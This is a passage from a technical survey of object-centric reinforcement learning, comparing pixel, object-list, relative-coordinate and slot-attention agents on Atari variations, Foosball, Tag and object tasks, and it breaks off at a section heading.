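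IMPALA, by contrast, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games, but its average over all the variations stayed above that of the professional game testers because it started so far ahead in some games. In Star Gunner, the professionals scored about 10,000 and IMPALA scored 167,000. When the mountains were removed from the background, IMPALA scored 171,000.

The 2025 study concludes from SCoBots and IMPALA that an agent's architecture matters more than its learning algorithm for adapting. The evidence for this is unclear because the main text states that IMPALA was the only pixel agent with a larger network, while the appendix describes PPO as also using an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, the network can't explain why IMPALA held up better than PPO.

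The comparison with people has weaknesses too. Everyone played the variation last, after up to half an hour with the same game, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The players were also beginners, and in Lazy Enemy they still lost heavily, with an average score of −12.2. The study compares how much each player's score changes, not how well they play.

Some variations also remove the source of the points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points. PPO scored 13,525 in the original game and 0 without the monkeys and falling coconuts. The agent had learned the wrong goal by pursuing the game's own reward. In the 2024 paper, even PPO agents trained on the version without monkeys scored 0, because they never found the way to the joey. Better perception would not have helped them find it. Delfosse and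 colleagues got SCoBots to finish the level by adding a reward for progress towards the joey, which was easy to write because both animals were on the list of objects.

### Why symbols do not remove a shortcut

Suppose the ball in Pong is 100 pixels from the top of the screen, the opponent's paddle is at 98 and the agent's paddle is at 60. The agent could follow the ball, which is 40 pixels further down, or the opponent's paddle, which is 38 pixels further down. Both rules move the agent's paddle down, and they agree in nearly every frame of training, so they earn nearly the same reward. If the opponent instead stands still at 40 while the ball flies to 100, and the agent's paddle is still at 60, the first rule moves it down and the second moves it up.

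The two rules are equally easy to state in symbols, since each compares two numbers on the object list. The list protects against shortcuts it can't express, such as those that rely on a background pattern or a colour it leaves out. But it includes the opponent's position, and nothing marks that as the wrong symbol to use.

An object list may even make agents more likely to learn this shortcut. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tests OCCAM, which gives the agent an input between raw pixels and an object list. A detector draws a box around every object, the program blanks out everything outside the boxes, and an ordinary image network plays from what is left. Some versions keep the objects' appearance, and others show only white boxes or a separate layer for each type of object. All the agents reached the maximum score of 21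 in normal Pong. In Lazy Enemy, the pixel agent fell to −4, the agents with masks scored between 8 and 20, and the agent with the object list scored −21, losing every point. With the opponent invisible, the object-list agent scored −20.9, while all the masked agents still scored 21.

Blüml and colleagues think this happens because image networks combine neighbouring pixels first. The ball has to come close to the agent's paddle to bounce off it, whereas the opponent is on the far side of the screen. A network that reads a list of numbers can combine the paddle's position with the ball's or the opponent's equally easily. Blüml and colleagues conclude that symbols are not needed to fix the Pong shortcut, contrary to what Delfosse and colleagues had argued for SCoBots. The evidence supports them in Pong, but they found the effect inconsistent across games, and their agents remained sensitive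 to changes in gameplay.

Masks that separate object types remove colour but keep the layout of the screen, and they also avoided the drawback SCoBots had in Breakout. In the 2025 study, the agent with one layer per object type scored 371 in the original game and 390 when the paddle and ball were red.

Symbols can also fail by leaving out something the agent needs. An agent that never sees the maze in Ms. Pac-Man can still learn its layout by bumping into the walls, but it learns only that maze. In the new maze, SCoBots scored 90, while random play scored 202. OCCAM has the same problem in River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river and the masks remove the banks. When Blüml and colleagues changed the river's course, the score of the agent with object masks fell from 7,939 to 2,904, while the pixel agent's score fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. The raw image was the more robust input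 here because it still contained the river.

The Freeway result is harder to explain. When the cars stood still, the object-list agent never crossed the road, while SCoBots crossed more often than they did with moving cars. The object-list agent may have learned to wait for a car to pass, in which case it would wait forever, but the study does not test this. SCoBots may have done better because they receive precomputed distances as inputs. On the same suite of variations, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* reports a 4% loss for an agent given positions relative to the player and a 30% loss for one given absolute positions.

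### Conclusions and follow-ups

The 2025 study concludes that a focus on objects helps but "alone is insufficient for robust generalization to simpler tasks". It still presents objects and other assumptions borrowed from human thinking as a better route than scaling up methods like IMPALA. The results don't settle this, because IMPALA kept the higher average score, while SCoBots retained a larger share of theirs.

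They also did not test an agent that plans. All the object-based agents were PPO policies, which react to what they see, whereas Schema Networks kept their scores in Breakout by planning with learned rules of motion. An agent that predicts where the ball will go does not need the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. It would still need to find a reward, so it might also fail at Kangaroo without monkeys.

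OCAtari, SCoBots, OCCAM and HackAtari all come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt, so tests by others would be valuable. Other researchers have begun to use HackAtari. For example, *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates its agents on HackAtari's Pong and on all 25 combinations of five paddle colours and five brick colours in Breakout. The 2025 study warns that researchers could tune agents to its particular variations, and that the variations have no common scale of difficulty.

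Overwriting a game's memory can only change what the game stores there, which in Kangaroo does not include the ladders. In a follow-up, *JAXtari*, the Darmstadt group therefore rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so that researchers can move the ladders, change the rewards or turn a bonus into a penalty with a few lines of code (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again performed worse on modified versions, now across a wider range of changes. They also learned the same shortcuts as in the original games, for instance in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. The new games supply object lists directly, and training for 100 million steps takes less than 17 minutes with the lists and under an hour with pixels. This speed comes from running thousands of games at once on a graphics processor and, with object lists, from not having to draw the screen,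 so it does not show how much experience the agents need.

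## Absolute or relative positions: a controlled comparison from 2026

SCoBots may have handled Freeway's stopped cars because they used the distances between objects instead of screen coordinates, but they also differed from the object-list agent in other ways. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Cedric Derstroff, Jannis Blüml and colleagues at Darmstadt tested this factor on its own. They gave the same networks the same objects, once with absolute positions (measured from a fixed point such as the corner of the screen) and once with positions relative to one chosen object.

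### Subtracting the anchor

The chosen object is the anchor, and the method is called ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor). In the Atari games, the anchor is usually the figure that the player controls. For an object i with position p and velocity v, the program computes

$$\Delta p_i = R(-\varphi)\,(p_i - p_a), \qquad \Delta v_i = R(-\varphi)\,(v_i - v_a)$$

where a stands for the anchor, φ is the direction the anchor is facing, and R(−φ) rotates the scene so that this direction is always the same. The figures in the Atari games have no meaningful heading, so for them the program only subtracts.

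In Asterix, the player runs along horizontal platforms, collects cauldrons and avoids lyres. Suppose Asterix is at row 1, column 0 and a cauldron is at row 1, column 5. The difference between their positions is (0, 5), so the cauldron is five columns to the right on the same platform and Asterix should run right. If Asterix is instead at row 3, column 4 and the cauldron is at row 3, column 9, all four coordinates change, but the difference and the correct action stay the same. An agent that receives absolute positions gets two different inputs, so it has to learn the response twice or learn that only the difference matters.

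On a toy board with 8 rows and 16 columns, Asterix and one cauldron can be arranged in 128 × 128 = 16,384 ways, but there are only 15 × 31 = 465 possible differences between their positions. A neural network doesn't have to be trained on every arrangement, because it responds similarly to similar inputs, so the real saving is probably smaller than the ratio of these two counts.

The proof that moving the whole scene changes nothing is short. If every object moves by the same amount b, the relative position is

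$$(p_i + b) - (p_a + b) = p_i - p_a$$

In the Atari games, an object's velocity is the difference between its last two positions, so b cancels there too. If the scene turns by an angle α, every difference turns by α and the anchor's heading grows by α, so the rotation R(−φ − α) undoes the turn. The network receives the same numbers and gives each action the same probability as before. This property, called invariance, is a reason to expect the efficiency and robustness that advocates of symbols promise. The agent can apply what it learns in one place everywhere else, and shifting the scene at test time doesn't change its action probabilities.

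The subtraction also discards the anchor's own position and velocity, which an agent may need near the edge of the screen, for instance. The agent can recover both if the list includes something that never moves, such as a goal. The goal's relative position shows where the anchor is, and its relative velocity is the anchor's velocity with the sign reversed. The agent can also work out where any two other objects are relative to each other. If a cauldron is at (0, 5) and a lyre at (0, 3), the cauldron is two columns beyond the lyre. Derstroff and colleagues therefore preferred a single anchor to a graph of all relations, which would have 45 pairs instead of nine for ten objects. They did not test such a graph.

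### Five agents on 13 games

The researchers trained five agents with PPO on 13 Atari games, for 40 million frames each and with five random seeds per game. One agent played from pixels. The other four received object lists that OCAtari read from the console's memory, and each paired one of two kinds of network with either absolute or relative positions.

The simpler network reads all the objects as one long row of numbers in a fixed order. The other, a transformer, takes in each object separately, combines each one with information from all the others, and averages the results. The average doesn't depend on the order of the objects, and the transformer can handle any number of them. The transformer with relative positions is called ORBiT (Object-Relative inductive-Bias Transformer).

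| Human-normalised score (IQM) | Absolute positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |

The pixel agent scored 0.69. Both agents with absolute positions did worse, although they received clean object lists and the pixel agent had to interpret the image. Relative positions raised both networks above the pixel agent, and the transformer slightly above the human reference score.

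This is the opposite of an earlier result. In 2023, Delfosse and colleagues trained simple networks on OCAtari's absolute positions for 20 million frames, and these agents matched or beat pixel agents on eight games. The choice of games probably matters. Three of the 13 games in the 2026 comparison (Alien, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man) take place in mazes, and OCAtari's lists don't include the mazes. The pixel agent clearly beat both absolute-position agents in all three.

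The scores for single games show what the averages hide:

| Average score | Pixels | Simple, absolute | Simple, relative | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,800 | 1,226 | 1,265 | 10,848 | 213,542 |
| Gopher | 1,149 | 2,611 | 6,808 | 2,866 | 7,985 |
| Tennis | −6 | 8 | 22 | 12 | 18 |
| Boxing | 92 | 93 | 91 | −11 | 90 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,907 | 2,399 | 3,643 | 217 | 2,449 |
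| Space Invaders | 735 | 367 | 488 | 424 | 513 |

In Asterix, the clearest example, relative positions barely helped the simple network. That network reads each object from a fixed place in its row of numbers, so it probably has to relearn "a cauldron five columns to the right" for every place in the row where a cauldron can appear. The transformer avoids this repetition because it processes every object in the same way. Only the transformer with relative positions reached a score of 213,542, and its scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 126,000.

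In Boxing, the simple network won easily with absolute positions, so these positions contain enough information to play well. The transformer lost with them, and part of its large gain from relative positions therefore comes from how badly it learned from absolute ones. Derstroff and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work and did not tune them for any agent. With other settings, the transformer might have done better with absolute positions.

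ORBiT's lead over the pixel agent also comes from a few games. It scored far higher in Asterix, Gopher, Breakout and Tennis, but the pixel agent had the higher average in eight of the 13 games, though only slightly in Alien, Boxing and Frostbite. The best evidence for relative positions comes from comparing them with absolute positions in the same network. The transformer did better with relative positions in 11 of 13 games, and the simple network did better with them in nine. The transformer did worse with them in Pong, and Derstroff and colleagues suspect that the missing absolute position makes that game harder. But the simple network scored 18 in Pong with either kind of position, so this can't be the whole explanation.

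### Shifted images and reordered lists

The researchers then tested the trained agents on changed games without further training. For each change they measured the share of performance an agent retained,

$$\varrho = \frac{r_{\text{var}} - r_{\min}}{r_{\text{org}} - r_{\min}}$$

where r_var is the score in the changed game, r_org the score in the original and r_min the lowest possible score. The table gives the loss, the IQM of this share subtracted from 100%.

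| Change | Pixels | Simple, absolute | Simple, relative | Transformer, absolute | Transformer, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture shifted | 88% | 44% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Object list reordered | – | 85–93% | 85–93% | about 0% | about 0% |
| HackAtari variations | 7% | 62% | 7% | 30% | 4% |

The first test shifted the game's content within the frame without cutting any of it off, which was possible in ten games. The object agents received the same shift in their coordinates. The pixel agent's performance dropped the most. Its early layers detect the same patterns everywhere in the image, but the later layers of such networks usually read the results by location, so a shifted picture gives them unfamiliar input. A pixel agent might well learn to handle this if its training images were randomly shifted, as Michael Laskin and colleagues proposed in 2020. The pixel agent in this test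 was trained without such shifts.

The agents with relative positions received identical inputs in shifted and unshifted games, so their true loss is zero, and the measured losses of 1% and 5% come from chance in the evaluation. These measured losses give a rough idea of the noise in the other results. The losses of 4%, 7% and 7% on the HackAtari variations are too close to rank the three agents.

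Reordering matters because a detector may list the same objects in a different order from one frame to the next. When the objects were reordered, the simple network failed almost completely, losing every point or nearly every point in Pong, while the transformer was unaffected. This was true with or without relative positions. An agent therefore needs relative positions to handle a shift and a network that ignores order to handle a reordered list.

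### Why the pixel agent lost only 7%

A loss of 7% seems small compared with the losses in the 2025 study of simplified games, in which the performance of pixel agents collapsed in many variations. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of variations and the averaging method.

Some of the 2025 study's variations only changed colours, which was enough to make pixel agents collapse. The 2026 comparison used ten variations, one per game, and none only recoloured objects. For example, the players swapped positions in Boxing, and the researchers added gravity to Breakout and removed a shield from Space Invaders. The pixel agent kept at least 85% of its score in eight of the ten games. In the other two it collapsed as pixel agents had in the 2025 study, from 3,907 to 466 in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze and from 285 to 46 in Frostbite with the ice floes moved. These collapses have little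 effect on the IQM. A plain average over the ten games gives a loss of about 18% for the pixel agent and 12% for ORBiT.

The formula makes little difference. It subtracts the lowest possible score, whereas the 2025 study subtracted the score of random play, but an agent that falls from 18 to −20 in Pong loses 97% by the first measure and 98% by the second. Training length doesn't explain much either. The agents in the 2025 study mostly trained for 200 million frames, five times as long, but the pixel agent that Blüml and colleagues tested against Pong's lazy opponent had trained for only 40 million, and its score collapsed too.

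Two results still conflict with earlier studies. The 2026 pixel agent scored 17 in Pong with or without a visible opponent, whereas the pixel agents in the SCoBots experiments did no better than random play once the opponent vanished. It also crossed the road in Freeway as often with stopped cars as with moving ones, unlike the PPO agent in the 2025 study. It is unclear why the results differ.

Relative positions removed the dependence on a visible opponent in Pong. With the opponent hidden, the simple network's score fell from 18 to −19 with absolute positions but stayed at 18 with relative ones. Blüml and colleagues had blamed object lists for losing the spatial structure of the image, and this result suggests that the absolute coordinates were more at fault than the list. However, SCoBots also received distances between objects and still learned to follow the opponent, so relative positions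 don't fully prevent this dependence. The 2026 comparison left out the lazy opponent, which was the harder test for most of the agents with object masks.

Drawing the objects is another way to keep the spatial structure. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) gave image networks a separate black-and-white layer for each type of object. They found that this made the agents much more robust to changes without further training. Adding the layers to the raw image also improved sample efficiency over pixels alone.

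Every agent failed in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, where ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214. Relative positions help when the relations between objects stay the same, but a new maze changes the routes between them, and neither absolute nor relative positions describe the walls.

### Table football

Derstroff and colleagues also trained agents on a simulated Foosball table, where each side slides and turns four rods carrying eleven figures in total. *Learning to Play Foosball* (2024), which introduced the simulation, notes that earlier learning agents had handled only parts of the game, such as shooting with the attacking rod or blocking with the goalkeeper. In the 2026 experiment, each agent learned the full game by playing against itself for about 6.6 billion time steps. To vary the practice, the researchers put only some of the rods in play on many of the simulated tables.

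None of the eleven figures on a side is an obvious reference point, so the researchers measured positions relative to the ball. They trained five copies of each agent and had every copy of one play every copy of another for 2,000 goals, or 50,000 goals per pairing. ORBiT conceded 73 of those 50,000 goals to the same transformer with absolute positions.

Both transformers had the same information, because the list includes the goals, which never move, so the ball's position and velocity on the table can be computed from the relative numbers. The agents differed only in whether they had to do the subtraction themselves, and the one that did was still badly outplayed after billions of training steps.

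The 73 goals also reflect a weak opponent, since the absolute transformer lost by almost 12 to 1 to a simple network that saw only the joints of the rods and the ball. That simple network scored 330 of 50,000 goals against ORBiT. The researchers did not test a simple network with relative positions in this game, so it is unclear how much of ORBiT's strength depends on the transformer.

### What happens with the wrong anchor

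To compare anchors directly, Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag, in which the player chases a fleeing target around a square arena. The arena also contains five moving distractors, which differ from the target only in type, and two stationary landmarks. After each catch, the moving objects reappear at random places.

Objects in Tag have headings, so the rotation in the formula applies. If the player faces north and the target is 3 units to the north, the difference is (0, 3) in east and north coordinates, and the rotation turns it into (3, 0), meaning three units straight ahead. If the player faces east and the target is 3 units to the east, the result is again (3, 0). In both cases the player should drive straight on. The player steers relative to its own heading, so the action needs no conversion. In a game with "north" and "east" as actions, the program would have to rotate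 the chosen action back.

The table shows the number of catches in 500 steps, after 3 million steps of training.

| Anchor | Transformer | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| A distracting object | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (absolute positions) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

When positions were measured relative to the player, the simple network did nearly as well as the transformer, so in this game the relative coordinates account for almost all of the gain. ORBiT also kept its score in tests with no distracting objects and with ten, whereas the simple network can't accept more objects than it was built for.

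Measuring from a fixed landmark subtracts the same constant from every position. The result doesn't change if the whole scene shifts, just as when positions are measured from the player, yet the agent did no better than with absolute positions. Invariance to shifts thus brings robustness to shifts whatever the anchor is, but it does not by itself make learning more efficient. Learning becomes more efficient only if the anchor is an object whose distance from the others determines what to do. With the player as anchor, the input directly contains the direction to the target, whereas with a landmark the network has to work it out from two sets of numbers.

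### The hand-picked anchor and the perfect list

A person chose the anchor for each environment. In most Atari games the choice is easy, because the player controls one figure. Foosball required some thought, and the results from Tag show how much a wrong choice hurts performance. The anchor must also exist and be identifiable at all times. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn to pick its anchor, or use several, but they have not tested either idea.

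They also assumed perfect object detection, and OCAtari comes close to this. *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) tested the effect of errors by adding random ones to the object coordinates given to language models playing Breakout. GPT-4o's score fell from 86 to 43 when the errors reached about 16 to 20 pixels. Claude 4 Sonnet's score moved between 53 and 88 across the noise levels. These models had not learned the game by reinforcement, so the results are weak evidence of how an RL agent would react.

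*Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an RL agent that used a graph of objects and their spatial relations to open a cabinet with a robot arm. It succeeded in 72% of attempts with a clean graph, 68% with small errors in the objects' positions, sizes and orientations, and 61% with larger errors. Position errors hurt performance most because the program computes relations such as "in front of" from the objects' positions.

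Relative positions may be more sensitive to errors in locating Asterix, because every other object's position is measured from his. If a detector misplaces a cauldron, one entry is wrong with either absolute or relative positions. If it misplaces Asterix, the agent with relative positions gets a wrong entry for every other object. For example, if the detector places Asterix eight pixels too far to the right, a cauldron that is really five pixels to his right appears three pixels to his left, and the agent runs the wrong way.

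## Objects discovered from images: what happens when nobody supplies the symbols

The agents with relative positions got their objects from a game console's memory, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. Labelling thousands of images by hand for every new environment is expensive. Garnelo and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a neural network should find the objects by itself, but their prototype only had to separate three shapes on a plain background. Researchers have since built much better networks and tested whether agents learn faster from the objects these networks find.

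### Splitting an image into slots

Many of these networks rely on slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each of which describes one small region and its location. The program also creates a handful of slots, which are vectors that start as random numbers. It then repeats the following steps, typically three times:

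1. It computes a matching score between every region and every slot.
2. It turns each region's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
3. For each slot, it averages the regions, weighted by these shares, and a small network uses the average to update the slot.

The share of region i that goes to slot j is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

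where x is a region's vector, s is a slot, k and q are learned transformations and D is the length of the transformed vectors. The sum runs over the slots, so a region that gives more to one slot gives less to the others. If it ran over the regions instead, as in most attention networks, several slots could settle on the same object.

For example, suppose the network describes the toy paddle game's one ball pixel as (2, 0) and its two paddle pixels as (0, 2), and slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the learned transformations and the scaling, and each slot becomes its weighted average of the pixels. The ball pixel scores 1.2 with A and 0.8 with B, so A gets 60% of it. B likewise gets 60% of each paddle pixel. Averaging moves A to (0.85, 1.15) and B to (0.50, 1.50). A's share of the ball rises to 67% in the second round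 and 77% in the third, and B's share of the paddle rises equally. A ends up with the ball only because its random starting point was slightly closer to it.

Only training makes the groups correspond to objects. During training, the network learns to reconstruct the image from the slots. A decoder turns each slot into a separate picture and a mask that sets the picture's weight at each pixel. The program blends the pictures and adjusts the whole network to reduce the difference between the result and the original image. Each slot can hold only a little information, and one object is probably easier to describe briefly than pieces of several, so the network tends to give each object its own slot.

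On images of up to six simple 3D shapes, the masks matched the true outlines with a score of 98.8%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. When Locatello and colleagues added slots at test time, the network still separated objects well in scenes of up to ten. But on images of Tetris-like blocks, one of five training runs cut the picture into stripes. Locatello's team expects the method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures.

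### How close a slot comes to a symbol

An object list's entry for a ball contains the word "ball", a column and a row, while a slot contains a long vector of numbers with no assigned meanings. Any slot can hold any object, and the order of the slots is random, so a policy can't rely on the player being in the first one. The ball may also be in a different slot in the next frame. Vakhitov and colleagues, whose object-based planner was discussed earlier with Breakout, reduce this problem by initializing each frame's slots from those of the previous frame.

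The slots do contain most of what an object list would. In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Yoon, Wu and colleagues trained small networks to read objects' properties from the slots of three slot-attention encoders. These networks got the colour right in 80% to 100% of cases and the shape in 84% to 100%, depending on the encoder and task.

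*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) turns each slot into 16 choices, each among 8 options. These choices are discrete, like symbols, but nobody has decided what any of the options stands for. Slots therefore divide the image into objects without naming them, and the policy has to learn what each slot's content means for its task.

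### Eleven encoders on the same tasks

Yoon and colleagues compared ways of turning images into input for a policy. Their four 2D tasks use images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which the agent is a red ball that can move up, down, left or right:

- In Object Goal, it has to reach a blue square without touching any other object.
- In Object Interaction, it has to push the blue square into a corner, and it can't push two objects at once.
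- In Object Comparison, it has to find the one object that has no duplicate, such as a green square among three blue triangles.
- In Property Comparison, the target is the only object with a certain colour or shape. Among a green triangle, a blue triangle and two blue squares, it is the green triangle, because nothing else is green.

Some encoders compress the whole image into a single vector, some produce one vector for each region of a fixed grid, and some produce one vector per object. Each type includes encoders trained together with the policy and encoders pretrained on a million images of randomly scattered objects. Each agent was trained with PPO for 2 million steps, with three random seeds. A reference agent received the true list of objects. The table shows success rates for some of the encoders.

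| Input to the policy | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True list of objects | 97% | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| One vector, learned with the policy | 99% | 78% | 23% | 23% |
| One vector, pre-trained (VAE) | 67% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Grid of regions, learned with the policy | 98% | 29% | 19% | 19% |
| Grid of regions, pre-trained | 90% | 5% | 22% | 22% |
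| Objects, learned with the policy | 97% | 49% | 54% | 57% |
| Objects, pre-trained (slot attention) | 98% | 0% | 98% | 95% |
| Objects, pre-trained (SLATE) | 99% | 79% | 98% | 98% |

SLATE is a version of slot attention in which a transformer redraws the image from all the slots together. In the comparison tasks, agents using SLATE did as well as agents given the true list. The ordinary image network, which learned a single vector along with the policy, succeeded about as often as an agent that walks to one of the four objects at random. The grid encoders also failed, although the same kind of transformer read their vectors. The parts of the image therefore had to be objects, because the task is to compare objects.

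In the other two tasks, the ordinary image network did as well as SLATE, and it learned Object Interaction in fewer steps. Going to a blue square doesn't require comparing objects, and an image network can learn to find one on its own. But when Object Goal had six objects instead of four, the image network's success rate fell from 99% to 75%, while SLATE's fell only from 98% to 95%.

Plain slot attention failed completely in Object Interaction. Yoon and colleagues suspect that SLATE's slots suit a transformer policy better because a transformer already processed them during pre-training. The network that processes the objects matters at least as much as the objects themselves. With the true object list, a transformer succeeded in only 3% of Object Interaction games, while a simple network reached the 80% in the table. With SLATE's slots, the transformer succeeded in 79% of games and the simple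 network, which can't handle slots in random order, in 3%.

Object representations also didn't make hard comparisons easy. When Yoon and colleagues allowed four colours, three shapes and two sizes in Property Comparison, no agent solved the task within 2 million steps, not even the one given the true list of objects.

### New colours and new shapes

Yoon and colleagues then changed the objects without retraining the agents. Extra objects did little harm to agents that had learned the comparison tasks, but new colours and shapes did much more. The table shows success rates in Object Comparison when new shapes replaced one or both of the familiar ones.

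| Input to the policy | Familiar shapes | One new shape | Two new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True list of objects | 93% | 37% | 21% |
| Slot attention | 94% | 74% | 57% |
| SLATE | 95% | 56% | 45% |

The agent with the perfect list fell to chance performance, while the agents with learned slots lost less. The list records each shape as a number, and the policy network had never received the number for a star. A star's slot probably still resembles the slots of shapes seen in training, because the encoder describes what things look like. A program that tested whether two shape numbers are equal would work with any shape, so the failure came from the network that read the list, not the list itself. The robustness that symbols bring is therefore limited when a neural network interprets them.

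The encoder's pre-training data matters too. In Property Comparison with two new shapes, SLATE's success rate was 66% when that data included the shapes and 53% when it didn't. Including new colours made hardly any difference.

### Computing cost

Finding objects takes computing time that step counts don't include. In wall-clock time, SLATE still learned the comparison tasks faster than the alternatives, and it was about as fast as the ordinary image network in Object Goal. In Object Interaction, it fell much further behind in wall-clock time than in number of steps. IODINE, an older object encoder, was so slow that Yoon and colleagues had to plot it on a separate chart, and it did worse than SLATE in every task.

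The 2 million steps also exclude the million pre-training images. Counting them as experience would raise the total to 3 million, although all four tasks shared one set of images, which contained no rewards. Images of randomly scattered objects were enough here because they show everything the agent will meet. Yoon and colleagues note that random behaviour often won't produce such varied images, for instance when interesting objects lie behind a locked door.

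### Objects inside a world model

Yoon and colleagues' agents only reacted to what they saw. Most newer work puts the discovered objects into a world model, which predicts how each slot will change after an action. The agent then plans with the model or trains on experience simulated by the model.

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) provides a clean test of what objects add. It starts with EfficientZeroV2, an agent that plans by searching through the predictions of its world model, and replaces its single description of the image with slots from a pre-trained encoder. The resulting agent, ObjectZero, learned to reach an object with a robot finger faster than the other object-based agents, but only about as fast as EfficientZeroV2. The two were also nearly equal at lifting a block with a robot arm. ObjectZero's computation also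 grows with the square of the number of slots because its model considers every ordered pair, which means 20 pairs for five slots and 90 for ten.

The group's next agent, COMET, is the planner from the Breakout discussion, which did gain from objects early in training. Its eight tasks include all the tasks used by Yoon and colleagues. Versions that predicted all the next slots from a single vector for the action did poorly, because all the information about every object had to pass through that vector. COMET therefore combines the action with each slot separately.

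Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent, STICA, needs no pre-training because it learns its slots while it learns to act. They gave it only 100,000 steps, a twentieth of what Yoon and colleagues allowed, and compared it with three agents whose world models have no objects: TWM, which they built STICA from; DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer; and TD-MPC2, which they left out of the two 2D tasks because it is designed for continuous actions.

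| Success after 100,000 steps | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Reaching (robot finger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 68% | 16% | 70% |
| TWM | 73% | 8% | 77% |
| TD-MPC2 | – | – | 59% |
| STICA | 74% | 33% | 87% |

STICA's advantage was largest in Object Interaction, where an image network had matched SLATE after 2 million steps. This suggests that object representations help more when experience is scarce. Nishimoto and Matsubara left out the two comparison tasks, where object representations had shown their largest advantage in 2023.

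The evaluation also included eight navigation tasks from Safety Gym, in which the agent has a first-person view and steers to a target or presses the right button among obstacles. STICA averaged 12.4 points, DreamerV3 10.2, TWM 8.4 and TD-MPC2 3.7. DreamerV3 won the simplest task, which has few objects, by 19.1 to 13.6.

Nishimoto and Matsubara removed STICA's parts one by one on two of these tasks and found that an object-based world model alone improved only marginally on TWM. Most of the gain came from the policy and value networks, which read the slots separately and weight each one by its relevance to the decision. Nishimoto and Matsubara call these weights causal, but they are learned relevance scores, not tested causes, as Vakhitov and colleagues point out about the same mechanism in COMET. Training STICA took about five days on one high-end graphics processor.

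*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds explicit interactions between slots. Its agent divides a task such as moving a kettle to the stove into contacts, first between arm and kettle, then kettle and stovetop. A high-level policy chooses the next contact, and a low-level policy brings it about. In simulated robot tasks, this agent learned more efficiently than agents using other world models.

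### Built-in structure or more data

An encoder that divides every image into objects saves the agent from having to learn to do so, but it also limits what the agent can see. Whether the benefit outweighs the limitation depends on how much data there is, and the best measurements of this come from outside RL. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested visual question answering, where a network answers questions about the objects in an image.

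They wanted to know how well networks handle new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube after training on red cubes and blue spheres. They reserved 20% of all possible objects for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of them. One network received the output of DINOv2, a large general-purpose image encoder, which describes an image with 256 vectors. The other received seven slots that slot attention had made from the same output. The slots contain 1,792 numbers per image, and the dense description contains 98,304. In both cases, a transformer with either two or five layers learned to answer the questions. These are the percentages of correct answers on one of the three sets of images, CLEVRTex:

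| Possible objects seen in training | Small transformer, dense | Small transformer, slots | Large transformer, dense | Large transformer, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots outperformed the dense description at every level with the small transformer. With the large one, the dense description did better when training was varied and about as well when it was not. The gaps were smaller on the other two sets, where slots with the small transformer ranged from 0.3 points worse to 1.6 points better.

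The amount of data had a similar effect. On one set, Kapl and colleagues varied the number of training images from about 1,000 to 40,000. With the small transformer, slots were better throughout, while with the large one the dense description overtook them only at the full 40,000. The dense description also takes more computation to process. On another set, it needed 1.5 times as much to match the slots' best result and three times as much to beat it by 3.5 points. Slots seem to discard details that a small or poorly trained network can't use but a large one can learn to use.

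The learned grouping was important. When Kapl and colleagues replaced slot attention with simple clustering into seven groups, accuracy with the small transformer was up to 16.5 points lower than with the dense description. Even perfect object descriptions did not ensure generalization. A network given the true properties of every object answered almost every question about new combinations after training on 80% of the objects, but it struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%.

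It is unclear whether the same crossover happens in RL. In Object Interaction, an ordinary image network caught up with object representations within 2 million steps, but in the comparison tasks it made little or no progress. Yoon and colleagues stopped training there, so more steps or a larger network might still have closed the gap. The comparison tasks give a reward only after a correct choice, which leaves an image network little to learn from. Pre-training avoids this problem because redrawing images requires no rewards.

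### What wrong objects do to a policy

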